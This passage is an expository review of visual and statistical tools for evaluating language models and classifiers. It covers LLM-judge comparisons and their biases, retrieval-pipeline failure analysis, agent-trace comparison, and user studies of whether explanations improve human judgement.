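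Graphs that software extracts from text contain more obvious errors. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses FoodAtlas, a graph of foods, chemicals and diseases compiled from over 155,000 scientific papers. The graph in CommonsenseVIS is only a reference for the user, whereas VArify also retrieves facts from its graph and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The user can then compare the answer with the retrieved facts, see how the program searched for them, and open the sentence a fact came from.

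Six food scientists tried VArify with GPT-4o, an older commercial model. Their discoveries concerned different parts of the system:

| What the participant noticed | What the participant found |
|---|---|
| Honey was in the answer but not in the retrieved facts | The claim had no visible support in the graph, which didn't make it false |
| Few foods had links to heart disease | The program had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition |
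| Blueberries supposedly contain curcumin | In the source, researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries |

The participant who found the second problem chose the broader term and reran the search, which returned more relevant facts. CommonsenseVIS has no equivalent of the third check, because it shows the links in ConceptNet without the evidence for them.

VArify shows a summary of the retrieved facts first and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box. Lee and colleagues chose this order because people in an earlier study with a simpler interface had read the answer first, then looked for facts that supported it. The new order prompted some participants to inspect the graph early, but one found it confusing and two sometimes overlooked the box. The researchers say their study doesn't establish that VArify improves verification, and they propose a controlled comparison with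 planted errors.

The food scientists noticed the error because they knew that blueberries don't normally contain curcumin. They also thought the graph had too few foods for heart disease and lacked the doses and concentrations needed to judge the links. If a relevant fact is missing from the retrieved facts and the user doesn't already know it, they can't tell from the screen that it is missing.

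## Comparing systems that write free text

Suppose the developer stops classifying reviews and asks a language model to summarise each film's reviews in two sentences. Almost every summary will be unique, so she can't sort them into the cells of a confusion matrix. She also can't check them against a single correct answer, because many summaries would be acceptable. If she sends the same prompt twice, she will probably get two different summaries, since these models usually choose each word partly at random.

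Comparison tools convert free text into ratings and properties that they can count. A person or another language model can read two answers and judge which is better. A program can extract properties, such as an answer's length or whether it contains an apology. If the raters give reasons, a program can also group the similar ones. Slices, histograms and linked tables then work much as they do for a classifier, but any errors in the ratings will affect what they show.

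### How little one comparison shows

Suppose the developer runs two versions of a prompt 20 times each on a task with a clear pass or fail. Version A passes 12 times and version B 16 times. The difference is 0.20, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{20}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{20}}\approx0.14$$

The 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the two versions could be equally good.

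A single side-by-side comparison is much weaker evidence. If the true pass rates are 60% for version A and 80% for version B, both pass or both fail 56% of the time, only B passes 32% of the time, and only A passes 12% of the time. So more than a quarter of the comparisons that show a difference favour the worse version. The developer would need about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size.

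To learn about performance in general, she should spread the runs over many prompts. With *n* prompts and *k* runs of each, the standard error of one system's average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)}$$

where *σ<sub>b</sub>* is the variation between prompts and *σ<sub>w</sub>* the variation between runs of the same prompt. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, running 100 prompts once gives a standard error of 0.05, while running 20 prompts five times gives 0.08. Repeated runs are still the only way to find out whether a failure on a particular prompt is consistent.

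### LLM Comparator

Google's developers often test a new model by having another language model, the judge, compare its answers with those of an older one. Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024) present *LLM Comparator*, a tool for exploring the results. They had talked to more than 20 engineers and researchers at Google, who typically loaded the ratings into spreadsheets and struggled to read long answers in them. People can also use the tool to compare two prompts for the same model, according to Google's *LLM Comparator* page.

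The judge reads a prompt and both answers, writes an explanation and chooses a rating on a seven-point scale. A program converts the rating to a score from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"). In the main example, the judge rates each pair six times, including three with the answers in reverse order. Model A wins if the average score is above 0.25 and loses if it is below −0.25.

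For example, the ratings might be 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 when A's answer comes first, and 0, 0 and −0.5 when it comes second. The judge seems to rate an answer higher when it comes first. The six ratings average exactly 0.25, which counts as a tie.

The six ratings all concern the same two answers, so averaging them reduces the random variation in the judge's ratings but not in the models' answers. If a model happens to write an unusually poor answer, that answer will get six poor ratings.

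The main part of the screen is a table of prompts, paired answers and scores. Charts beside it address three questions:

- **When does a model do better?** The tool shows the average score and win rate for each type of prompt, such as coding or email writing, with 95% intervals.
- **Why does the judge prefer it?** Another language model summarises the judge's reasons, and the tool groups them under headings such as "is more concise".
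- **How do the answers differ?** The tool counts phrases that are common in one model's answers and rare in the other's. Users can also write their own rules, for instance to count words or detect bulleted lists.

To group the reasons, the program gives a language model a sample of 200 and has it propose three to five headings. It assigns each reason to every heading whose embedding is similar enough, then repeats the process on the unassigned reasons until it has ten headings. In an earlier paper with the same title, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) noted that embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. The later version therefore averages the embeddings of three paraphrases, which makes it less likely to group "provides more creative text" with "provides more detailed text".

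Kahng and colleagues tested how well the tool assigns reasons to headings on ten pairs of models, using a separate model to decide which headings applied to each reason. The overlap between the tool's assignments and that model's was 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard clustering methods. But only 43% of the reasons fitted any of the ten headings. The summaries also leave out minority opinions, so if four of six ratings favour A, the tool summarises only those four. The reasons themselves are a model's written explanations, which may not reflect what determined its ratings.

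### A 54% win rate

Kahng and colleagues describe a scenario based on real use, with the details changed. An engineer's new model has a 54% win rate against its predecessor. It does especially well on news, where the judge's most common reason for preferring it is "is more detailed", followed by "provides more up-to-date information". The older model's answers often contain "I'm sorry but", because it lacks recent information. Because the new model hardly ever apologises, the engineer worries that it may be inventing facts and consults a colleague.

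Her suspicion is sensible, since a judge without access to recent news can't tell a current fact from an invented one. The new model's answers are also longer, so "more detailed" may partly reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. The 54% may also be due to chance. With 300 prompts and no ties, its 95% confidence interval would be 48% to 60%, and she would need about 600 prompts to exclude 50%.

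In a study with six Google employees, each participant spent about 45 minutes on one of their own recent evaluations. One hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them, a simple way to check whether the judge was reliable. Another searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to find refusals. A third noticed a type of prompt with an unusually high win rate, looked at the word counts and found irrelevant answers only one or two words long.

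In a survey of 26 repeat users, 18 said they often read individual answers, and 22 were satisfied with how the tool supports this. Only 12 were satisfied with its search for patterns. More than 1,000 people opened the tool in its first five months, but only about 280 analysed three or more evaluations, so the survey reflects the views of people who kept using it.

### Biases of judging models

Early studies found that judges often preferred whichever answer came first. This bias has faded in general-purpose models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The study sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge changes its verdict by chance. If a judge repeats its verdict 97% of the time on an identical prompt and 90% of the time when the answers swap places,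 order accounts for the 7-percentage-point increase in changed verdicts. These models hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) also found almost no order bias in five slightly older models, with scores of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Two different answers of similar quality would be harder to judge.

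Length bias is still common, but its direction varies. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, using pairs that should have tied:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
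| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Lukassen and colleagues (2026) tested five judges, and all were biased when the better answer contained padding. Such padding causes a wrong verdict only if the judge marks the answer down for it, so newer judges may penalise long-windedness too heavily. Developers therefore can't assume that longer answers have an advantage.

The more worrying results are in the last column of the table, which compares answers with headings, lists and bold text against plain prose with the same content. In a small check with 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A team could raise its win rate just by training a model to use more bullet points.

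A judge may also favour its own answers. *MM-JudgeBias*, a 2026 test of judges that read both images and text, still found this tendency. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that it is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer simply because it is better. Human ratings of the same pairs can help separate the two explanations. If people prefer the judge's answers as often as the judge does, there is no sign of bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges can also favour particular model families. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), telling a judge that an answer is its own or another model's can bias the verdict.

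Each of the usual remedies has a limit:

| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate both orders, then average or call a disagreement a tie | Order | Doubles the cost |
| Hide the models' names | Labels | A judge may still favour a familiar style |
| Choose a judge from another model family | Self-preference | Leaves biases about length and formatting |
| Give both answers the same formatting | Formatting | Hides a difference that users may care about |
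| Tell the judge to ignore length and style | Length, formatting | The judge may not comply |

Soumik got the best results by asking judge models for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, with the two responses shown in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%, the highest in the study. Some of the gain may come from ties, because a pair is recorded as a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, and a tie counts as correct if people also called it one. The best judge still disagreed with the human label in 29% of cases, so developers should compare a sample of verdicts with their own judgments.

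Using cheaper judges can reintroduce old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. These cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language models, but all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

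### What developers ask of evaluation tools

Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA*, interviewed 22 people who build chatbots that answer questions about data with charts and text. They also watched 16 data analysts use such a chatbot. The developers described five problems:

- They compared models by hand across spreadsheets, slides and screenshots.
- Public benchmarks didn't contain the vague or specialised questions that their users ask.
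- Models that did well on demonstration data often failed on the company's own.
- Evaluation programs produced technical logs that product managers and designers couldn't read.
- Standard scores treated answers as right or wrong, although many were partly right.

One developer said that an answer is sometimes "close enough to be useful", while a valid-looking chart can be misleading. In response, Palani and Setlur built Lexara, a tool that gives partial credit. A chart that counts items when it should add up quantities can score 70% for its data. A pie chart scores 50% for chart type if a bar chart would have been better. A question may have several acceptable answers. The user can open any score to see how the actual output differed from the expected one.

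Lexara uses a judging model to score qualities such as coherence and insight, and recommends choosing one from outside the model families under test. It gives the judge examples rated by analysts and has it score each answer against a reference. It also instructs the judge to ignore style, and shortens answers or equalises their length, though this could remove a useful part of a longer answer.

By default, Lexara runs each combination of model and prompt three times, and users can choose any number of runs from one to five. Unlike LLM Comparator's six ratings, these runs produce new answers, so they reveal some of the model's variation. But even five runs leave the pass rate on a single question very uncertain. If a model passes three out of five, the 95% Wilson interval for its true pass rate is 23% to 88%.

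Six developers used Lexara for two weeks and ran 38 experiments. One noticed that empty charts had received high scores because the program compares each chart's written specification, and these specifications looked nearly right. Another kept a separate tally and disagreed with the tool's recommended model. Both cases show why users need to see the outputs behind a score.

When two participants rated 120 answers by the same criteria, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.45 for interactive features to 0.80 for the best text measure. For the more subjective criteria, human ratings aren't a very reliable standard for the program to match.

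### Tracing a wrong answer through a pipeline

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents and then give the results to a language model. A wrong answer may come from the search or from the model. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing versions of the whole pipeline.

The user chooses options for the length and overlap of the text chunks, the embedding model that finds relevant chunks, the reranker that sorts them, the number of chunks that go into the prompt and the model that writes the answer. The program runs every combination on the 2,556 questions of MultiHop-RAG, a dataset about news articles. Each question requires evidence from several documents, and the dataset records which sentences are needed. Answers can have at most three words, so a judging model can easily compare them with the correct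 ones.

The program then gives each wrong answer the first label that fits:

| Check, in order | Label |
|---|---|
| The documents don't contain the answer, but the system gives one | Missing content |
| The output has the wrong format | Wrong format |
| Less than 70% of the evidence is among the chunks considered for ranking | Missed the top-ranked documents |
| Less than 70% of the evidence reaches the prompt | Not in context |
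| All the evidence reaches the prompt | Not extracted |
| None of the above | A judging model chooses between "incorrect specificity", "incomplete" and "unknown" |

The 70% rule is meant to allow for partial evidence, but it has no effect on questions with two or three evidence sentences, because two out of three is only 67%. For those questions, any error that passes the fourth check has all its evidence in the prompt, so the fifth check always applies to it and the last row never does. If the model wrote "France" when the answer was "Paris", the label would be "not extracted", although "incorrect specificity" describes the mistake better.

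When the user selects two pipelines, a diagram shows how many questions moved from one outcome to another. One expert used it to study overlap between chunks. Average accuracy and the standard search scores were nearly the same with no overlap as with an overlap of 100 or 200 units. But the diagram showed that without overlap, fewer questions failed because the search missed the evidence, and more failed because the evidence ranked too low to reach the prompt. The expert concluded that adding a reranker should help. This is a reasonable next step, but Tian and colleagues don't report whether it worked.

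Another expert expected the largest embedding model and reranker to work best, but that pair reached 55% accuracy, while the smallest versions of both reached 59%. After he added a medium-sized embedding model and shorter chunks, the best combination reached 60%. If each figure covers all 2,556 questions, the difference between 55% and 59% is probably real, but the one-point difference between 59% and 60% is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 points. The best combination also had an advantage because he picked it from at least 12 after seeing their scores, so new questions would provide a fairer test.

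To check whether a chunk of the prompt caused a wrong answer, the user can remove the chunk and generate a new answer. If the new answer is right, the chunk may have caused the error, or the change may be due to chance. The user should therefore generate several answers with the chunk and several without it.

Four practitioners tried the tool by following these two case studies. They gave the failure diagram 4.75 out of 5 and the overview 4.0, and all said they would use the tool again. The failure labels confused one practitioner. Another found that a single case could contradict his hypothesis, so he had to read many more to find out whether it was an exception.

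### Comparing agents' action records

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by searching the web, writing code or running programs. Developers can learn little from the final answer about where a run went wrong, and the logs can be very long. *AgentTrails* (2026) explains that developers can't simply line up the logs by tool name or position, because agents repeat some steps, skip others and try different routes.

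*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated runs of the same task by looking for shared milestones, such as "found the share price". It splits the coordinating agent's messages where the topic changes suddenly, and a language model turns the segments into suggested milestones. The developer edits these, and a language model judges which milestones each run reached. A diagram shows where runs succeeded, failed or recovered.

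An expert used InconLens on five runs in which Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished the task, but they failed at different points. Some kept searching websites for prices, while more successful ones wrote a program to fetch the data. The original logs showed that websites had blocked the browsing agent with a CAPTCHA, but it kept trying. The expert suggested detecting such loops and switching strategy sooner.

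The logs are strong evidence of what happened in those runs, but five runs are too few to show how often it happens. Yan and colleagues don't report testing the suggested fix. They warn that the language model can misjudge whether a run reached a milestone, so developers should confirm important differences in the logs, as this expert did.

Other recent tools organise the records differently. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the logs of programming agents into graphs of problem-solving phases, so that users can compare successful and failed runs. In *TraceView* (2026), users label the relations between an agent's thoughts, actions and results. *Atlas* (2026) links several views of a long run through records of where each piece of information came from.

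### What still works with closed models

Most of these comparisons need only text, which makes them well suited to commercial models. Lexara treats every model as a service that receives and returns text, and Lukassen and colleagues tested their judges through paid interfaces. The limits depend on how much of the surrounding system the user controls:

| Operation | Possible with black-box access? |
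|---|---|
| Sample answers repeatedly, rate them, count their properties and group the reasons | Yes |
| Remove a document from the prompt and generate a new answer | Yes, if the user controls the prompt |
| Tell a search failure from a model failure | Only if the user can see the retrieved documents |
| Compare agents' steps | Only if the user has the logs |
| Calculate how probable an answer was | Only if the service returns token probabilities |

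A developer who builds a search pipeline around a closed model can therefore use most of RAGExplorer's functions, but a customer of a finished chatbot may see only the answers. Kahng and colleagues suggest adding attributions to LLM Comparator. For a closed model, these would have to come from query-based methods such as MExGen.

The number of queries is the other constraint. Comparing two models on 500 prompts takes 4,000 queries if each model answers each prompt once and each pair of answers is rated six times. It takes 20,000 if each model answers each prompt five times, giving five pairs per prompt, and each pair is still rated six times.

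## Whether these tools improve users' judgement

Studies of visual tools for examining models measure four different outcomes, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Each needs its own design:

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| People like the tool | Ratings, or whether people keep using it | Another tool, if the claim is that they prefer this one |
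| They find real faults | Faults that the researchers planted or confirmed separately, and false reports | The same time spent with a simpler tool |
| They predict the model better | Correct predictions of its output on new inputs | The same examples without explanations |
| They make better decisions | Decisions that turn out to be right | The model's advice without explanations, and the model alone |

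The evaluations of the What-If Tool, Shared Interest and CommonsenseVIS lacked these comparisons, and MultiViz's prediction experiment had no group without explanations.

### Predicting what a model will answer

A poorly designed prediction test can make any explanation seem helpful. The film classifier is right 93% of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanation and judged each review themselves would correctly predict most of its answers. Some explanations also reveal the model's answer. For example, LIME's output can include the predicted probability.

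Hase and Bansal avoided both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and they never asked participants to predict the answer for an input whose explanation they could see. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests with 2,166 predictions, some about a classifier of film-review excerpts and some about a model that predicted income from census records.

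In one version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other version, participants saw an input and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to an edited copy of the input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

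Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on census records. The table gives the change afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| The most similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
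| A series of edits that reverses the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records produced a clear gain, of 11.3 points. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because participants saw the material a second time. But this was true for every method, and the other four gained at most 5.3 points on the same records, so practice probably doesn't explain all of LIME's gain. On text, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a useful improvement.

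One film review shows why text was difficult. The model classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, but its prediction turned negative after an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words. Anchor's rule was that a review with "bittersweet" is positive, which doesn't apply to a review without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to all three replaced words. Only 7 of 13 participants correctly predicted that the model would classify the edited review as negative.

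Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings didn't predict success. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the best rated, yet they brought no clear improvement on either kind of data.

### Changing a classifier's verdict

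Hase and Bansal's participants could only read examples. In the experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people could also edit the text and watch the prediction change, as they can in the What-If Tool or LIT. The 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People tell them apart correctly only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't do well by relying on their own opinion of a review.

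For each review, participants guessed the classifier's verdict and then had three minutes to edit the text and lower its confidence. They had to preserve the experience that the review described. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" was acceptable, but inventing rude staff wasn't. They saw explanations while editing 20 training reviews, but not while editing 10 test reviews. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

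| Explanation during training | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts reversed in training | Verdicts reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a simpler copy of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

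No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated Gradients helped people reverse verdicts while the highlights were visible, but not after the highlights were removed. Only the group with the word list was clearly better at reversing verdicts in the test.

To make the list, Arora and colleagues had BERT label about 13,700 other hotel reviews and trained a simple linear model to reproduce those labels. The linear model matched 88.2% of BERT's labels. The list gave the 20 words that most strongly favoured each label in the linear model. Anyone who can query a classifier could make such a list without seeing its internals.

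LIME failed even though participants paid attention to its highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of the first substitutions in a review changed a word in the most highlighted fifth. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence less than editing those highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the simpler copy. A list for the whole dataset is also easier to reuse on the next review than highlights for a single text. This supports combining an overview with single examples, although the overview here was just a printed list.

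Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw predictions for about 225 different texts, yet the group without explanations still guessed only 57.1% of verdicts correctly. But every group could edit, so the experiment can't show whether people learn more by editing than by reading.

### Misreading the highlights

An accurate attribution is of little use if people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shading at random, so it was unrelated to the words.

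The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings, so they broadly read the display as intended. But words also seemed more important as they got longer, up to about eight letters, and when they were strongly positive or negative. They seemed less important in long sentences. Ratings also drifted upwards during the session.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 people and German sentences, then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores for a sentiment classifier. The effect of word length was the only one of these distortions that appeared in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found this effect again with SHAP values on Wikipedia texts.

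The likely cause is that the shading fills the space behind a word, so a long word gets a bigger patch of colour. In a film review, "n't" would look less important than "disappointing" even if both had the same score, and a developer checking for negation could overlook it. Bars of equal width above the words removed this effect, but most of the other distortions remained. A program that adjusted the colours to compensate for people's biases stopped the drift during the session but introduced a different distortion for word length.

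Readers also substituted their own opinion for the model's. One participant saw a full stop shaded red, couldn't see why it would matter, and gave it a 3. This habit is a problem for anyone looking for faults in a model, because a strong highlight on a word that shouldn't matter is often the best clue. The message headers that LIME highlighted in the newsgroup posts were one such clue.

### Data scientists and planted faults

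In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists would notice six planted problems of the kind they meet at work. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a version of the census data, a trained model and either SHAP or InterpretML as an explanation tool. InterpretML takes a model simple enough to read directly and plots its parts.

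Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. This average overstates what they noticed unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and ten of the 11 doubted it. Four of the other problems were faults in how the data recorded age, type of employer, education and working hours. Participants noticed these in 11 of 44 opportunities, or 25%.

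To create the age fault, the researchers had replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38, which produced a sharp spike in the chart. Only four people questioned the spike. Another saw it and didn't know the reason for it, but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to mention a suspicion or significantly less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately explain what the score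 on the chart for a single prediction meant.

The two studies show that a popular tool and a short tutorial aren't enough to make professionals question what they see. Neither study had a group without a tool, so the results don't establish that the tools made anyone's judgement worse.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured decisions directly. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, partial dependence plots and a what-if function for changing the applicant's details. They reached these through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces:

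| Interface | Correct decisions | Agreed with the model | Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chat with fixed options | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chat that returned to the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Chat run by GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether or not it was right. The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant (p = 0.059), though a small benefit is possible. In every group, participants would have done better on average by accepting all of the model's advice. Those who used the GPT-4 chat took the longest, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for those given advice alone.

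The participants had the what-if function alongside four other explanations, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Most had no background in machine learning. A developer looking for bugs has a different task, since she can rerun the model and read the code instead of just accepting or rejecting each answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested a language model's explanations of its own answers. They showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. With GPT-4's explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions per condition, the accuracy gain is smaller than its standard error of roughly 2.6 points. Participants made their predictions without the explanations first, so a second look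 at the questions may account for some of the extra confidence.

Language models gained much more when they made the predictions. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. But these models could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored as low as 40.5% on yes/no questions. That is below chance, which suggests that refusals counted as errors, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. Either way, a model is a poor substitute for a human participant here. The same caveat applies to Mayne and colleagues' more favourable results for written explanations, since they also had models make the predictions.

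Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither tested a developer's tool such as LLM Comparator. The earlier pattern also appeared with chat interfaces and written explanations, which raised people's confidence or compliance much more than their accuracy.

### Forty slices and two false alarms

In the experiments above, participants were told what to look at. In an interactive tool, people choose for themselves, and the more slices of the data they examine, the more likely they are to find one with a high error rate by chance. The film classifier made 59 mistakes on 872 sentences, so a random slice of 50 sentences would contain between three and four on average. Just under 5% of such slices would contain seven or more, which is at least twice the usual error rate.

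Suppose the developer looks at 40 such slices, each defined by a word that has nothing to do with the model's errors. If she treats any result with a probability below 5% as a discovery, the expected number of false alarms is

$$40\times0.05=2$$

If an analyst looks at 40 independent slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. She might remember two striking slices and forget the other 38. In a linked display, she may not think of this as testing, because she rejects most slices at a glance.

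The same arithmetic applies to user studies. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons and found two significant results, when one would be expected on average if no explanation had any effect. Kaur and colleagues planned five comparisons for each of eight outcomes, 40 in total, and didn't correct for the number. They did specify these comparisons before the analysis and labelled later ones as exploratory, so readers can count them. Their strongest results had p-values far below 0.001, which chance is unlikely to explain even among 40 tests.

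The developer could make her standard stricter by dividing 5% by the number of slices. With 40 slices, each slice's result would need a probability below 0.125%, which means at least ten mistakes among the 50 sentences. But she would then miss many real problems. If the model's true error rate on a slice were 14%, twice its usual rate, the slice would reach ten mistakes only about 15% of the time. She would also have to keep an accurate count of everything she had looked at.

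It is usually better to explore freely and then test the few most interesting findings on data not used in the search. If she tests the two false alarms on new sentences at the 5% level, on average only 0.1 of them will pass. Fragments of the same review must not appear in both sets, or the new data will partly repeat the old. She also should not revise her idea and retest it on the new data each time a test fails, because she would then be using that data for exploration.

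New data can confirm that mistakes are more common in sentences with a certain word, but not that the word causes them. To test that, a user needs to edit sentences she hasn't studied. She could write down what she expects, replace the word and rerun the model. Replacing a different word in the same sentences would show how often any edit changes the prediction.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) automates a similar process for language models. Its program, CHIVE, samples a model's answers to many prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour and investigates each case by editing the prompt. The paper's test of an explanation is whether it helps predict what the model will do with related prompts. The process yields thousands of explanations, so a developer who wants to act on one should still test it on edits that CHIVE didn't use to find it.

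### Finding hypotheses and proving them

Designers of visual tools can reply that they want to help people discover hypotheses, not prove them. This position fits Zhang and colleagues' warning that users must verify what they find with Manifold. Xing and colleagues list help with forming hypotheses among the benefits that researchers attribute to visualisation.

The reply is reasonable, because a source of suspicions can be useful even if many are wrong. Suppose a developer examines 100 slices, ten of which reveal real faults. If she notices eight of the ten and also flags 5% of the other 90, she will have 12 or 13 suspicions, about a third of them false. Finding eight faults is worth the afternoon it might take to check them all.

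But this works only if people do the checking, and many of Kaur and colleagues' participants accepted what they saw. It also doesn't justify stronger claims, such as Xing and colleagues' statement that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. The survey counts what papers report that their users did, but it doesn't test whether those users did better than they would have without the tool.

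Researchers can fairly compare a tool for finding hypotheses with a simple list of errors if they check every hypothesis on new data and count false alarms as well as confirmed faults. Designers could make this checking easier by having the tool hide part of the data until the user has written down a hypothesis, and show how many slices the user has already opened.
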